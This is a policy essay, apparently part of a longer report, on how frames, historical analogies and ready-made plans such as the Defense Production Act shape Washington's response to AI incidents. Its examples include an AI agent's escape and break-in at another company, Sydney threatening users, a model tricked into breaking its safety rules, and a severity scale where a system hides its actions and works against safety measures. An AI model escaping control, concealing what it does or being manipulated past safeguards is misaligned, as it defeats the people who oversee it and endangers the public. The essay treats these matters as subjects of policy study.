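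This approach weakens the argument that the Commission's proposal isn't securitization because a DX rating is a modest legal measure. Governments often build exceptional policies out of ordinary laws. One study in the review gives the example of airport waiting zones, where ordinary legislation produces an unusual kind of detention. But if ordinary laws and office habits can count as securitization, an analyst can find it almost anywhere, and the claim that Washington has securitized AGI becomes very hard to refute.

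### How far Washington had gone

*Against Aschenbrenner* was followed in 2025 by an essay in which the same author argued that Washington had securitized a general technology race with China but had not accepted AGI as a struggle for survival. Some people wanted AGI treated that way, but other concerns were still considered. Officials disagreed about what they were trying to secure, and the dispute over export controls was partly about how much economic dominance mattered. The test is whether security overrides everything else, as it overrode many civil liberties after September 11, and AGI was far from meeting it.

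The evidence on the other side consists mostly of statements, such as Jacob Helberg's claim about China and House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning about losing the race. Johnson's warning and War on the Rocks' assessment of the nuclear comparison both came after the 2025 essay, so the essay's judgment may be out of date. But Johnson and Wright were talking about AI in general, which ranges from chatbots to superintelligence. An official can want American companies to sell more AI than Chinese ones without believing the country's survival depends on reaching AGI first.

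The essay's distinction also fits what the government did. A Congress that believed the country would fall if China reached AGI first would probably have done more than set up a committee. People could also still publicly propose delaying AI rather than racing to build it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face break-in, that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. The report doesn't show what officials thought of the idea.

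The distinction might matter less in an emergency than in theory. The 2025 essay conceded that even the weaker talk of a technology race made people in Washington reluctant to discuss slowing down. Officials who have spent years trying to beat China at AI in general could approach AGI the same way without ever deciding that it was special.

### What 25 texts can show

The most systematic evidence about the language comes from *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), which analyzes 25 speech acts from American government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press (CNN and the New York Times). Each text had to come through an established channel, such as an official report, and from someone with the authority or influence to shape public debate. The researchers searched government websites for documents that explicitly discussed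 AI together with security or emerging threats, and deliberately kept some that contradicted one another. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation," and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

Of the 25 texts studied, 23 discussed AI as a security matter, using threat-based or risk-based language. Threat-based language identifies an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. Risk-based language describes conditions that could lead to harm, often without an enemy, and supports precautions such as monitoring and safety margins. The other two texts treated AI as ordinary politics.

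The contrast is clearest between two official documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up about 20 percent of the coded passages and "militarization" under 2 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, another body that advised Congress, the figures were about 3 percent and 11 percent, and the researchers counted 696 references to China. The researchers suggest that an institution's mandate shapes how it talks about AI. The party in power might matter too, but they had too few documents to tell, and one order from Trump's first term leaned toward the language of risk.

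Most of the technical and scientific texts presented humanity as the thing to protect. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Aschenbrenner's essays and Project 2025, the conservative policy agenda, were exceptions.

So both languages were in official use before the Commission made its proposal, which is evidence against the idea that Washington had only one way to talk about AI. The study can't show which was more common, because the researchers chose the texts by hand and code counts partly reflect a document's subject. A Congressional Research Service report titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, for example, scored nearly 44 percent for militarization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention the Commission's Manhattan Project as an example of what securitization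 can make acceptable, but acceptance is the point in dispute, and a study of texts can't show whether readers were persuaded.

### Why humanity is hard to defend

Securitization on behalf of all humanity is a form of macrosecuritization, and it has a poor record. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) discusses one reason, which is that states easily come to see each other as threats, while a speaker who wants to protect all of humanity struggles to find an audience. Unlike a nation, humanity has no government or army, and it lacks the rival that nations usually have, unless the AI itself is that rival.

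Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked in a dissertation completed shortly before his death in 2023 why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against dangers that could end civilization. According to the abstract, reprinted in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, such action depends mainly on whether the great powers agree, since no world authority can act for humanity. In each great power, people who want to protect humanity compete with people who want to protect the nation. Sears thought that the stability of the distribution of power, each side's sway over the state, and leaders' beliefs about the threat influence who wins. When these factors favor those who want to protect the nation, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger, and the powers compete when they need to restrain themselves.

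Sears studied attempts to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI since 2014. The AI case was unfinished when he wrote, so it is closer to a prediction than a test. Other scholars explain the failures differently. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) attributes them to how people think about time, because a threat to humanity's existence implies that humanity's time may run out. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) attributes the nuclear powers' refusal to disarm partly to their need for a stable sense of identity. Either factor could contribute alongside rivalry, but if these factors matter a great deal, ending talk of a race would help less than Sears's argument implies.

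*Against Aschenbrenner* applies Sears's thesis to *Situational Awareness*. Deogin argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed only to predict. The essays mention "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and they briefly dismiss a pause as "clearly not the way." The word counts are weak evidence, because Aschenbrenner also wrote at length about the danger of losing control. A better argument is that his plan to use part of a long lead for safety requires a change of mind. To get the lead, the government would have to convince itself that the nation's survival depended on winning, and then stop believing this in order to slow down.

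One reader objected that the essay made Aschenbrenner's bet look less reasonable than it is, because he thought researchers could solve the control problem within months if they had enough of a lead. If six months of careful work would be enough, a government might manage the pause even while it feared China. If the work would take ten years, no plausible lead would be long enough. Another reader thought that Aschenbrenner had overstated his case but that the opposite conclusion was no more certain.

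A third objection to *Against Aschenbrenner* was that its argument was partly true by definition. Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure includes failing to reduce the danger, so calling such failure dangerous adds nothing. The essay's author admitted that the wording was poor and the definition slippery. The remaining claim, that talk of national survival tends to defeat cooperation, is historical and depends on a handful of cases. The same reader asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor a shared effort to protect humanity was likely. The essay partly answers this by arguing that ordinary measures, such as technical standards and tests of AI models, need no securitization and that a race for survival would put them at risk.

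### Available, dominant or institutionalized

The race reading can exist before an accident in three senses, which need different evidence. One is availability. A reading is available if people have already stated it publicly, so an official can use it without inventing it. The race reading has been available since 2024 at the latest. But so has the control reading, in the Center for AI Safety's statement and elsewhere, so availability can't explain why an official would choose one over the other.

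A frame is dominant if most of the officials who matter think of it first and everyone else has to argue against it. The frame of a general technology race with China was probably dominant in Washington by 2025. The more specific belief that the nation's survival depends on reaching AGI first probably was not, although the language used in 2026 suggests that it was gaining acceptance.

An institutionalized frame is built into laws, budgets and job descriptions, so it shapes the response to a crisis even if nobody argues for it. After the runaway agent's two-day outage, the report might go by default to an office whose job is to keep ahead of China, and its staff would ask what China could learn from the escape because that is what they always ask. The Commission's program would have created many such offices for AGI. Without the program, anyone who wanted to make the outage a reason to race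 for AGI would still have had to argue for it.

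## How an existing frame decides what an ambiguous incident means

On the first morning of the runaway agent's two-day outage, all anyone can see is that servers are failing. Anyone who wants the outage to count as a reason to race toward AGI, or to slow down, has to persuade people who don't yet know what happened. An event like this goes through roughly five overlapping stages before it has an accepted meaning: first reports, attribution to a cause or culprit, competing accounts of what it means, an account that officials and the news media keep repeating, and the account that people remember. An existing frame can affect any of these stages.

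### First reports and attribution

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay by Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes a hypothetical disaster whose cause is unclear at first. An AI that runs intensive-care machines decides that letting patients die would minimize cost and suffering, and several thousand die. Reporters learn of the deaths one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power outage, and another blames a bad firmware update, based on an IT worker's best guess. Commentators complain about the country's aging medical technology, and one victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those who believe the finding would rather argue about end-of-life care.

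Elmore chose details that suit the argument, and in a real case the company's logs might reveal the AI's role within hours. How long attribution takes depends a lot on the kind of incident. When intruders broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, how quickly they changed their code showed that AI agents were doing the work. A pandemic would be much harder to attribute. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and to blame an AI for a future pandemic, they would have to show that someone had designed the virus and had needed an AI's help. The AI company's records might prove it, unless the company had deleted them or the designer had spread the work over several accounts.

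Even a firm attribution to AI doesn't settle which reading is right, because people also want to know whose AI it was and whether anyone was directing it. Some will also deny that the incident matters. A commenter on Elmore's essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern as saying that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation." Gwern had in mind the Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which threatened some of its users in 2023. This alarmed people who were already worried about AI, but many others found it funny because Sydney plainly couldn't carry out the threats. Microsoft treated it as a bug to patch. People can always read a near miss as evidence that disaster was close or, because nothing terrible happened, that the danger was exaggerated.

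### Who wins the argument over what it means

Once people roughly agree on the facts, those with careers or policies at stake start to argue about what follows from them. *Crisis exploitation* (2009), by crisis management researchers Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell, calls these arguments framing contests and distinguishes three positions. Some people treat the event as an unfortunate incident that requires no change. Others accept that it is serious but see it as a threat to existing policies, which they want to defend. Their opponents see it as proof that those policies have failed.

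After the two-day outage, the AI company would probably take the first position and attribute the outage to a configuration error. An administration that had promoted fast AI development might take the second and warn that hackers and overeager regulators both threatened American leadership. The race reading fits this defensive position well, but it also fits the third. An advocate of a crash program could complain that the government had left a vital technology to careless companies.

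Boin and colleagues drew on 15 crises to suggest that the outcome depends on factors such as whether the cause seems to lie within the government's responsibility, how long its leaders have been in office, and whether experts or politicians run the inquiry. Fifteen cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors. The work mainly adds that an official may promote the race reading to deflect blame, without having believed it beforehand. From the outside, this looks just like the influence of a frame.

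The people competing to frame an event aren't equally powerful, either. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, developed the cascading activation model in an article, *Cascading Activation* (2003), and a book, *Projections of Power* (2003). According to Sparrow's (2004) review of the book, frames in this model flow mainly downward, from the White House to other Washington elites (such as members of Congress, former officials, lobbyists and academic experts), then to journalists, and then to the public. Journalists also get some frames directly from the administration. At each level a frame activates thoughts and feelings that people already have, so some frames spread more easily than others. Some influence also runs upward, because politicians adjust to the coverage they get or expect, and news organizations adjust to public opinion.

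If the president's first statement about the outage mentions China, reporters will ask members of Congress about China, and the evening news will carry their answers. A senator who would rather discuss testing standards will have to change the subject first.

Entman compared American news coverage of two airliner shootdowns. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and in 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290. The coverage mostly treated the first as a moral outrage and the second as a technical failure. Part of the contrast may have been deserved, because the American crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for a warplane. But the comparison suggests that if similar AI systems escaped from an American and a Chinese laboratory, Americans could easily see the American escape as an engineering problem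 and the Chinese one as recklessness, or even as an attack.

Later research supports the model but shows its limits. *American atrocity revisited* examined how Americans learned about the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. The Nixon administration played down the massacre, stressed the pressures on the soldiers and blamed a few low-ranking men. The press largely repeated this account, even though Democrats in Congress challenged it forcefully and consistently. In an experiment on American adults, however, Rowling, Sheets and Jones (2013) found that readers judged a drone strike more critically when somebody had contested the official frame. The results are compatible because an experimenter can ensure that readers see the challenge, while news editors decide how much of it to print.

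A frame that everyone shares at first may not last. Vultee's *Securitization as a Theory of Media Effects* found that different parts of the American media shared the idea of a "war on terrorism" after September 2001 but diverged over the following years. An early consensus can still have lasting effects if Congress passes laws and budgets while it holds.

Entman built the model for foreign policy and for an older kind of news business. *Time to protest* (Calvo, 2018) applied it to social media, where users pass on messages that fit their beliefs, so a frame can spread among people who never hear the White House version. An accident at an American AI company also starts as a domestic story, and the president has less control over those. It becomes a foreign policy story when somebody connects it to China, so an official who does this moves the argument to the area where the White House usually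 has the most influence over the news.

### What the Manhattan Project analogy supplies

The model explains how an account spreads but not why an official would think of the Manhattan Project. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) drew on declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to conclude that leaders use historical analogies to make decisions as well as to justify them afterward. Three analogies could account for the American choices in Vietnam: the Korean War, the 1938 Munich agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954.

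In a later essay, *Beware of Munich* (2021), Khong wrote that an analogy suggests how much is at stake, whether acting is morally right, what to do, and how likely that is to work. President Lyndon Johnson wrote in a note to himself about Vietnam, "To give in = another Munich." Because the note was private, it is better evidence of what Johnson thought than a speech would be. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told Johnson that the comparison was wrong but did not persuade him.

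An official who thinks of the Manhattan Project after the outage sees national survival at stake and believes building the weapon is right because the rival is worse. The official's answer is a crash program, which seems likely to work because it worked last time. An official who thinks of Chernobyl instead sees a flawed reactor, a badly run test and a reason to inspect other reactors, with no rival involved.

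Khong also pointed out that the Munich analogy depends on an unproven assumption, that Hitler would have backed down if Britain had been firm. People who use the analogy can therefore assume the outcome they want. The Manhattan Project analogy makes it easy to assume that Germany would have built the bomb first if the United States had held back. Germany had not come close, but fewer people know this than know about the bomb.

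Khong's evidence is stronger than most in this area, but it comes from one war with unusually good records. It also shows that an available analogy does not always shape the decision. Dien Bien Phu was a recent defeat in the same country and a warning against sending troops, but the analogies that favored intervention prevailed. Something else must have made them more persuasive, such as the president's generation or the fear of looking weak. Other factors would also determine which analogy persuaded an official who could think of both Los Alamos and Chernobyl.

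### The example in odds

A calculation with invented numbers can show how much a starting frame matters. If officials think the main danger is three times as likely to be a rival getting ahead as losing control, their odds are 3:1 for the race reading. An incident is evidence for whichever reading makes it more likely. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the incident's probability under the race reading to its probability under the loss-of-control reading.

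Suppose that an escape from an American laboratory favors the control reading 6:1. The audience's odds for the race reading then fall from 3:1 to 1:2, so it now leans toward the control reading. An accident of unknown origin favors neither reading, so the odds stay at 3:1. A suspected Chinese system favors the race reading 3:1, which raises the odds to 9:1. The table repeats the calculation for a second audience that starts with no preference (1:1). The percentages are the probability each audience assigns to the race reading.

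| Incident (invented numbers) | Reading it favors | Audience that starts at 3:1 | Audience that starts at 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from a US laboratory | Control, 6:1 | 1:2 (33%) | 1:6 (14%) |
| Accident of unknown origin | Neither | 3:1 (75%) | 1:1 (50%) |
| Suspected Chinese system | Race, 3:1 | 9:1 (90%) | 3:1 (75%) |

Both audiences favor the control reading after the American escape and the race reading after the suspected Chinese one. The starting frame determines whether an audience favors racing only when the origin is unknown. The gap between the audiences is also widest in that case, at 25 percentage points, compared with 19 for the American escape and 15 for the suspected Chinese one. The first audience keeps its threefold head start in all three cases, but clear evidence can outweigh it.

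The order in which news arrives doesn't affect this calculation if people discard evidence that turns out to be false, but they often don't. Suppose the first reports blame a Chinese system, and the first audience moves from 3:1 to 9:1 in favor of racing. A week later, investigators establish that the system escaped from an American laboratory. The audience should return to 3:1 and then apply the new evidence, which would bring it to 1:2. If it applies the new evidence to 9:1 instead, it ends at 9:6, or 3:2, and still favors racing. An early mistake about whose system was responsible can therefore change the outcome even if everyone eventually accepts the correction.

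### When danger counts as proof of power

A weakness of the calculation is that it assumes both audiences agree about what each incident is evidence for. An escape provides at least two pieces of evidence. The engineers lost control of their system, which favors the control reading. The system was also skilled enough to get out and break into another company, and to someone who already sees AI as a strategic weapon, that skill shows how valuable the weapon is. If the skill favors the race reading as strongly as the loss of control counts against it, 6:1 in each direction, the two cancel out and the American escape leaves the odds at 3:1.

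This is the strongest way a frame could work, because repeated evidence would overturn an ordinary starting preference. In the first version of the example, a second American escape would move the odds from 1:2 to 1:12, and hardly anyone would still want to race. If danger counts as proof of power, ten escapes would leave the odds at 3:1. And if the skill favored racing 12:1, a single escape would double the odds to 6:1, and more frightening accidents would produce more enthusiasm. People in this audience could accept everything in the technical report and still want to go faster, without being dishonest or misinformed.

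The reasoning has some merit. A system that can break into well-defended networks is powerful, and a government would have good reason to worry about a rival that had one. But the reasoning overlooks that the owner couldn't direct the system. Kuiken's reply to Axios about losing control omits this too.

AI companies use a milder version of this argument. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign in which its model Claude had done most of the work. The company asked why it should keep developing such models, and answered that the abilities that helped the attackers also made Claude crucial for defense. Anthropic has a product to sell, but it may well be right, since defenders can use the same skills to find and repair weaknesses. The argument is weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. If Anyone Builds It describes a hypothetical case in which a terrorist gets a model's help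 by tricking it into breaking its safety rules. The AI companies then explain that the model was too dumb to notice the trick and that the solution is a smarter one.

*Warning shots a theory*, an essay written after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, predicts that leaders will react very differently. It argues that politicians could wait for most disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at risk, but that AI could kill everyone, including them. If they realized this, they would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power, without waiting for an accident. The essay's best comparison is with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

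Governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons early, but several responded first by trying to build them. The essay notes that after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but disagreed about the details. By then the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was working on it. So the example fits the idea that leaders treat danger as proof of power at least as well as it fits the hope expressed in the essay. But leaders who believed that a superintelligence would obey nobody would have no reason to want one, so the disagreement is about whether an accident could convince them of that.

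An experiment could test for this effect directly. Researchers would describe an AI system's escape from an American laboratory to officials or voters, varying the system's skill but not the damage it did. They would then ask how powerful AI is, how well its makers can control it, and whether the country should speed up or slow down. If people who favored racing wanted to go even faster after reading about the more skilled system, while agreeing that its makers had lost control of it, they would be treating danger as proof of power. If they became more willing to slow down, they would just have started with a strong preference for racing.

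After a real accident, researchers could compare what the same officials wanted before and after. Public statements would be weak evidence, because an official might cite the accident to support a program they wanted for other reasons. Private notes and minutes like the ones Khong used would be much better. It would also help if officials had said beforehand what would change their minds. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends making such commitments early, before panic and self-interest affect judgment. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, who said much stronger regulation might be justified given stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail to write workable rules. That is better than no commitment, but it doesn't specify which incident would qualify. Gwern complained that people who wait for a warning shot are only promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them.

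### What different incidents favor

The table lists five kinds of incident that often come up in discussions of AI disasters. It gives a rough judgment of which reading each supports at face value, and of the best argument for a different conclusion.

| Incident | At face value | Another way to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from a US laboratory | Strongly favors control | The system's skill shows why the United States must master it first |
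| Misuse by terrorists | Mildly favors race, through demand for better defensive AI | Every stronger model gives terrorists more help |
| Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by a rival state | Favors race | Building stronger models is pointless until the companies can protect them |
| Breakthrough by a rival | Strongly favors race | The rival may be unable to control it either, so both sides have a reason to negotiate |
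| Unattributed attack | Favors neither | People supply the culprit they already suspect |

Only one of the five incidents, the escape, supports the control reading without further argument, and it loses its force if people treat danger as proof of power. The other four either favor racing or can be read that way. Most real incidents may still not favor racing, because escapes might be far more common than thefts or breakthroughs.

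The theft of a model's weights is a weaker reason to race than it seems. If the US government learned that China had stolen the best American model, it might want to build a better one quickly. But China could steal that one too, so the theft is also a reason to secure the laboratories first, which would slow the work.

An AI system's escape from a Chinese laboratory would show that China had a powerful system and that its makers couldn't control it. The loss of control should worry Americans about their own laboratories, which use similar methods. But the coverage of the two airliners suggests that many would mainly notice that the system was Chinese.

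### When a warning shot leads to restraint

Advocates of a halt to frontier AI have listed conditions a warning shot must meet to produce real limits on development. It has to come early enough to matter. People have to notice it, feel it as a sudden event rather than a gradual trend, and be surprised enough to reconsider their views. They also have to connect it with AI and direct their anger at AI development. Finally, someone needs to have a workable policy ready.

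The classification above covers only the connection to AI and the direction of the anger, so an incident that favors the control reading could still have no effect. In 2021 criminals locked up the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the operator shut it down, and drivers lined up to panic-buy gasoline. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. That attack was far more technically sophisticated, but it made little lasting impression outside the security community. Visible disruption seems to matter more than how much an attack alarms experts.

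The incidents that would alarm the public are less likely to support the control reading. A runaway agent would frighten specialists, but an outage at a company most people have never heard of wouldn't disrupt their lives. Pandemics and blackouts would get everyone's attention, but those are more likely to be misuse, which is a reason to build better defenses. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a reason to expect this pattern. An AI that causes a disaster people can recover from is probably much weaker than superintelligence, so the disaster would provide little direct evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

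The same advocates largely agreed with the classification when they applied their conditions to particular cases. A pandemic would be sudden and impossible to ignore, but investigators might never trace it to an AI, and governments would want AI to help fight it. Generals who saw AI win battles would want more of it. After a cyberattack on a power grid, people might demand AI defenses or blame the hostile country that carried it out. But the advocates left the case most favorable to caution, an AI system that escapes on its own, for future work. So their pessimism is well supported for misuse and military AI but largely untested for escapes.

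Surprise also depends on the frame. An official who already expects AI to become a decisive weapon won't be surprised when an agent breaks into a network, and will see little reason to reconsider. Someone who thought of AI as a tool for writing emails might change their mind completely. Elmore similarly argues that a disaster works as a warning shot only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean, so campaigners have to explain the risk beforehand. Elmore's own warning shot was seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, a harmless event that many other people saw as a business opportunity.

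If existing frames matter this much, advocates of caution can prepare one too. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that because the response to an ambiguous incident could plausibly go either way, work done in advance could make a large difference. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, attempted something like this in February 2026. IST's *Q&A* (2026) describes a five-level severity scale for loss of control, meant to help policymakers decide when to step in. Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether people can still reverse the situation. At Level 4, a system might be hiding what it does and working against the safety measures. Steven Kelly, one of the scale's designers, called loss of control a national security problem whichever country builds the AI, and said it wasn't about one country gaining an advantage.

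The scale could reduce confusion in the first days, because officials would have agreed beforehand on what to look for. The two-day outage would probably rate no higher than Level 3, since engineers shut the agent down. But the levels measure how much control people have lost, and an official who takes a system's danger as proof of its power could accept a Level 4 rating and conclude that the United States needed a better version before China had one.

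## How a plan already written becomes the response to a crisis

A government can start racing for AGI after an accident even if few of its officials supported a race beforehand. Suppose on the second day of the outage, the president asks what the government can do by Friday. The staff don't have time to design a program, so they look for what already exists, such as unused legal powers, old draft orders and bills that died in committee. If most of these would speed up AI development, most of the president's options will too, whatever the staff think about the runaway agent.

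A frame shapes the response to an incident by changing what people think the incident means. A ready plan can be adopted without changing anyone's mind, because the incident only gives officials an occasion to use it. Historians could roughly tell afterward which had shaped the response. If it was a frame, the government's measures should match the diagnosis of the outage. If officials mainly used a plan they already had, the measures might fit the diagnosis badly, and drafts of them would predate the outage.

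### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon explained why ready plans matter in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy. He described problems, policies and politics as three "streams" that flow mostly independently. Problems are conditions that people want the government to do something about. Policies are the proposals that congressional aides, academics and lobbyists draft and revise for years, often with no prospect of success. Politics includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups. A large change becomes likely when somebody joins all three, which is possible only during a short "policy window." A crisis or a new administration can open one. The window closes when attention moves on, when officials feel they have done something,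 or when nobody has a workable proposal.

Advocates often have a proposal before they have a problem for it to solve. In one of Kingdon's examples, supporters of federal money for mass transit promoted it as a cure for traffic jams, then for air pollution, and later as a way to save energy. Advocates of an AGI Manhattan Project could do the same. In 2024 they presented it as an answer to China, but they could present the same program as the answer to a runaway agent, a stolen model or a cyberattack on the banks.

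Kingdon also found that specialists drop proposals that look impractical or too expensive. The Commission's recommendation does poorly by this standard because it named no agency or budget. In a crisis, people could quickly call for a "Manhattan Project", but someone would still have to write the program.

The disaster policy scholar Thomas Birkland studied the kind of crisis that can open a policy window, which *After Disaster* (1997) calls a "potential focusing event". Such an event is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. It affects a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. These events are called "potential" because many of them change nothing. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that much depended on whether an organized group was ready to use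 the event. Scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation after earthquakes, but no comparable group did so after hurricanes, when Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

Advocates of caution can use a policy window too. Congress had argued for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and lawmakers passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. But a terrible event and a ready proposal are sometimes not enough. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a Senate proposal to expand background checks for gun buyers fell short of the 60 votes it needed. In Kingdon's terms, the political conditions were missing. Researchers mostly study the disasters that people remember, so nobody has a reliable figure for how often focusing events lead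 to new laws, and the true rate is probably lower than the famous cases suggest.

### What a crash program could use

A crash program would need money, contracts, priority for scarce equipment, some power over the companies, and people and places to do the work. The government already had part of each before July 2026.

The priority comes from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president put defense orders ahead of everyone else's. According to the Department of Defense's (2002) manual for its buyers, a contracting officer marks a contract with a rating, adds delivery dates and a standard statement, and signs it. The contractor must then pass the rating on to its suppliers, who must pass it on to theirs. Officials rarely need to step in. An electrical transformer manufacturer with a two-year backlog would have to build the AI project's transformers before those of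 its other customers.

Most Pentagon contracts already carry the lower rating, DO, which puts them ahead of commercial orders. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and only the secretary of defense can approve a DX rating, according to a Department of Defense list of DX programs (2022). Programs that have held it include the submarines that carry Trident missiles, the B-2 bomber and the president's aircraft. USCC wanted Congress to make the secretary give AI a DX rating, but the secretary could already approve one.

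A rating gives an order priority but doesn't increase the supply of transformers. If everything in the AI "ecosystem" had a DX rating, the orders would also compete with one another and with those for the missile submarines. Under the Pentagon's own rules, a contractor that wants a rating for its own computer has to show that the computer is the smallest that will do the job, and a rating for a supercomputer needs written approval from a senior official. The Pentagon would have to ask the Commerce Department to rate the construction of a privately financed data center, because it can't do so on its own authority. An administration in a hurry could probably change many of these rules without Congress.

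Congress has to keep renewing the Defense Production Act. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The act was in force in July 2026, and a stopgap funding law later moved its expiry from September 30 to December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Older laws would let the government obtain supplies for the armed forces during a lapse, but they might not cover a civilian AGI program.

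A House bill to renew the act for five years would limit the president's use of the priority powers to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41-0 in April 2026. It is meant to restrain presidents, but it could make an AI accident more useful to supporters of a crash program. They would need an emergency to get a DX rating, which existing law doesn't require, so they would have a reason to call the accident an emergency.

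Money is harder to find. The Defense Production Act lets the president support industry with loans, purchases and subsidies, and the process can start quickly. On October 22, 2026, President Trump made oil production eligible for such support by memo, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. But purchases and subsidies totaling more than $50 million for one industrial shortage generally need an act of Congress, with some exceptions. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the Defense Production Act since fiscal year 2020, for purposes including vaccines and munitions. That is less than 4 percent of the $350 billion or more that four American companies invested in 2025 alone, mostly in data centers for AI.

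The Pentagon could also use its existing budget to buy more from the AI companies. In July 2025 it awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The multiyear contracts the Commission wanted would be harder to sign. The stopgap law's money can't pay for new Pentagon programs or multiyear contracts, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, which describes this as a standard provision. Congress often starts the fiscal year with a stopgap, so an accident in October could create an opportunity for new programs just when the Pentagon can't start them.

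The government may only want to buy AI from the companies that make it. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but the United States never needed a Manhattan Project to control those industries. It mostly bought their products and kept the last few steps of making a weapon secret. If AGI is similar, an administration could respond to a crisis by signing larger contracts and otherwise leave the companies alone. The comparison is weaker if a rival could get most of what it needed by stealing a single model.

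### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The government's power to force a company to help is much less certain than its power to put its own orders ahead of other customers'. It came close to testing its power to force a company in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon did not allow the military to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Officials warned that if he did not, they might label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act and use its software anyway, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

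Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the law gave neither side an easy case. The act lets the government make a company accept a contract and allocate the company's services, though the government has rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions, the act's broad language might favor the government. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, a court might see this as an order for a new product, which the act does not clearly authorize. Forced retraining could also violate the company's right to free speech, a question the courts had not settled.

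Rozenshtein also noted that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. Other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic still refused, and the administration labeled it a supply-chain risk instead of invoking the act. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim criticized the threat, warning that using the act as a weapon against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

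AI companies might resist a crash program less than Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's demand to give up restrictions it cared about, because an order to build AGI faster would pay them for something they were already trying to do. They would have more reason to fight if the government wanted to take over their laboratories. The government could not do that under the Defense Production Act, because the act's power to requisition property expired in 1953.

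### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a ready-made program was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) describes a race for dominance in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." But the order does not mention AGI, and its purpose is narrower. It directs the Energy Department to build a shared platform on which scientists can train AI models on government data and use AI agents to test hypotheses, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

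Unlike the Commission's proposal, the order puts one official, the energy secretary, in charge and sets deadlines. The secretary had 90 days to identify the available computers and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. The second deadline fell on August 21, 2026, so the department was preparing a first working version of the platform when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The department also had supercomputers, and its national laboratories had long experience of keeping secrets.

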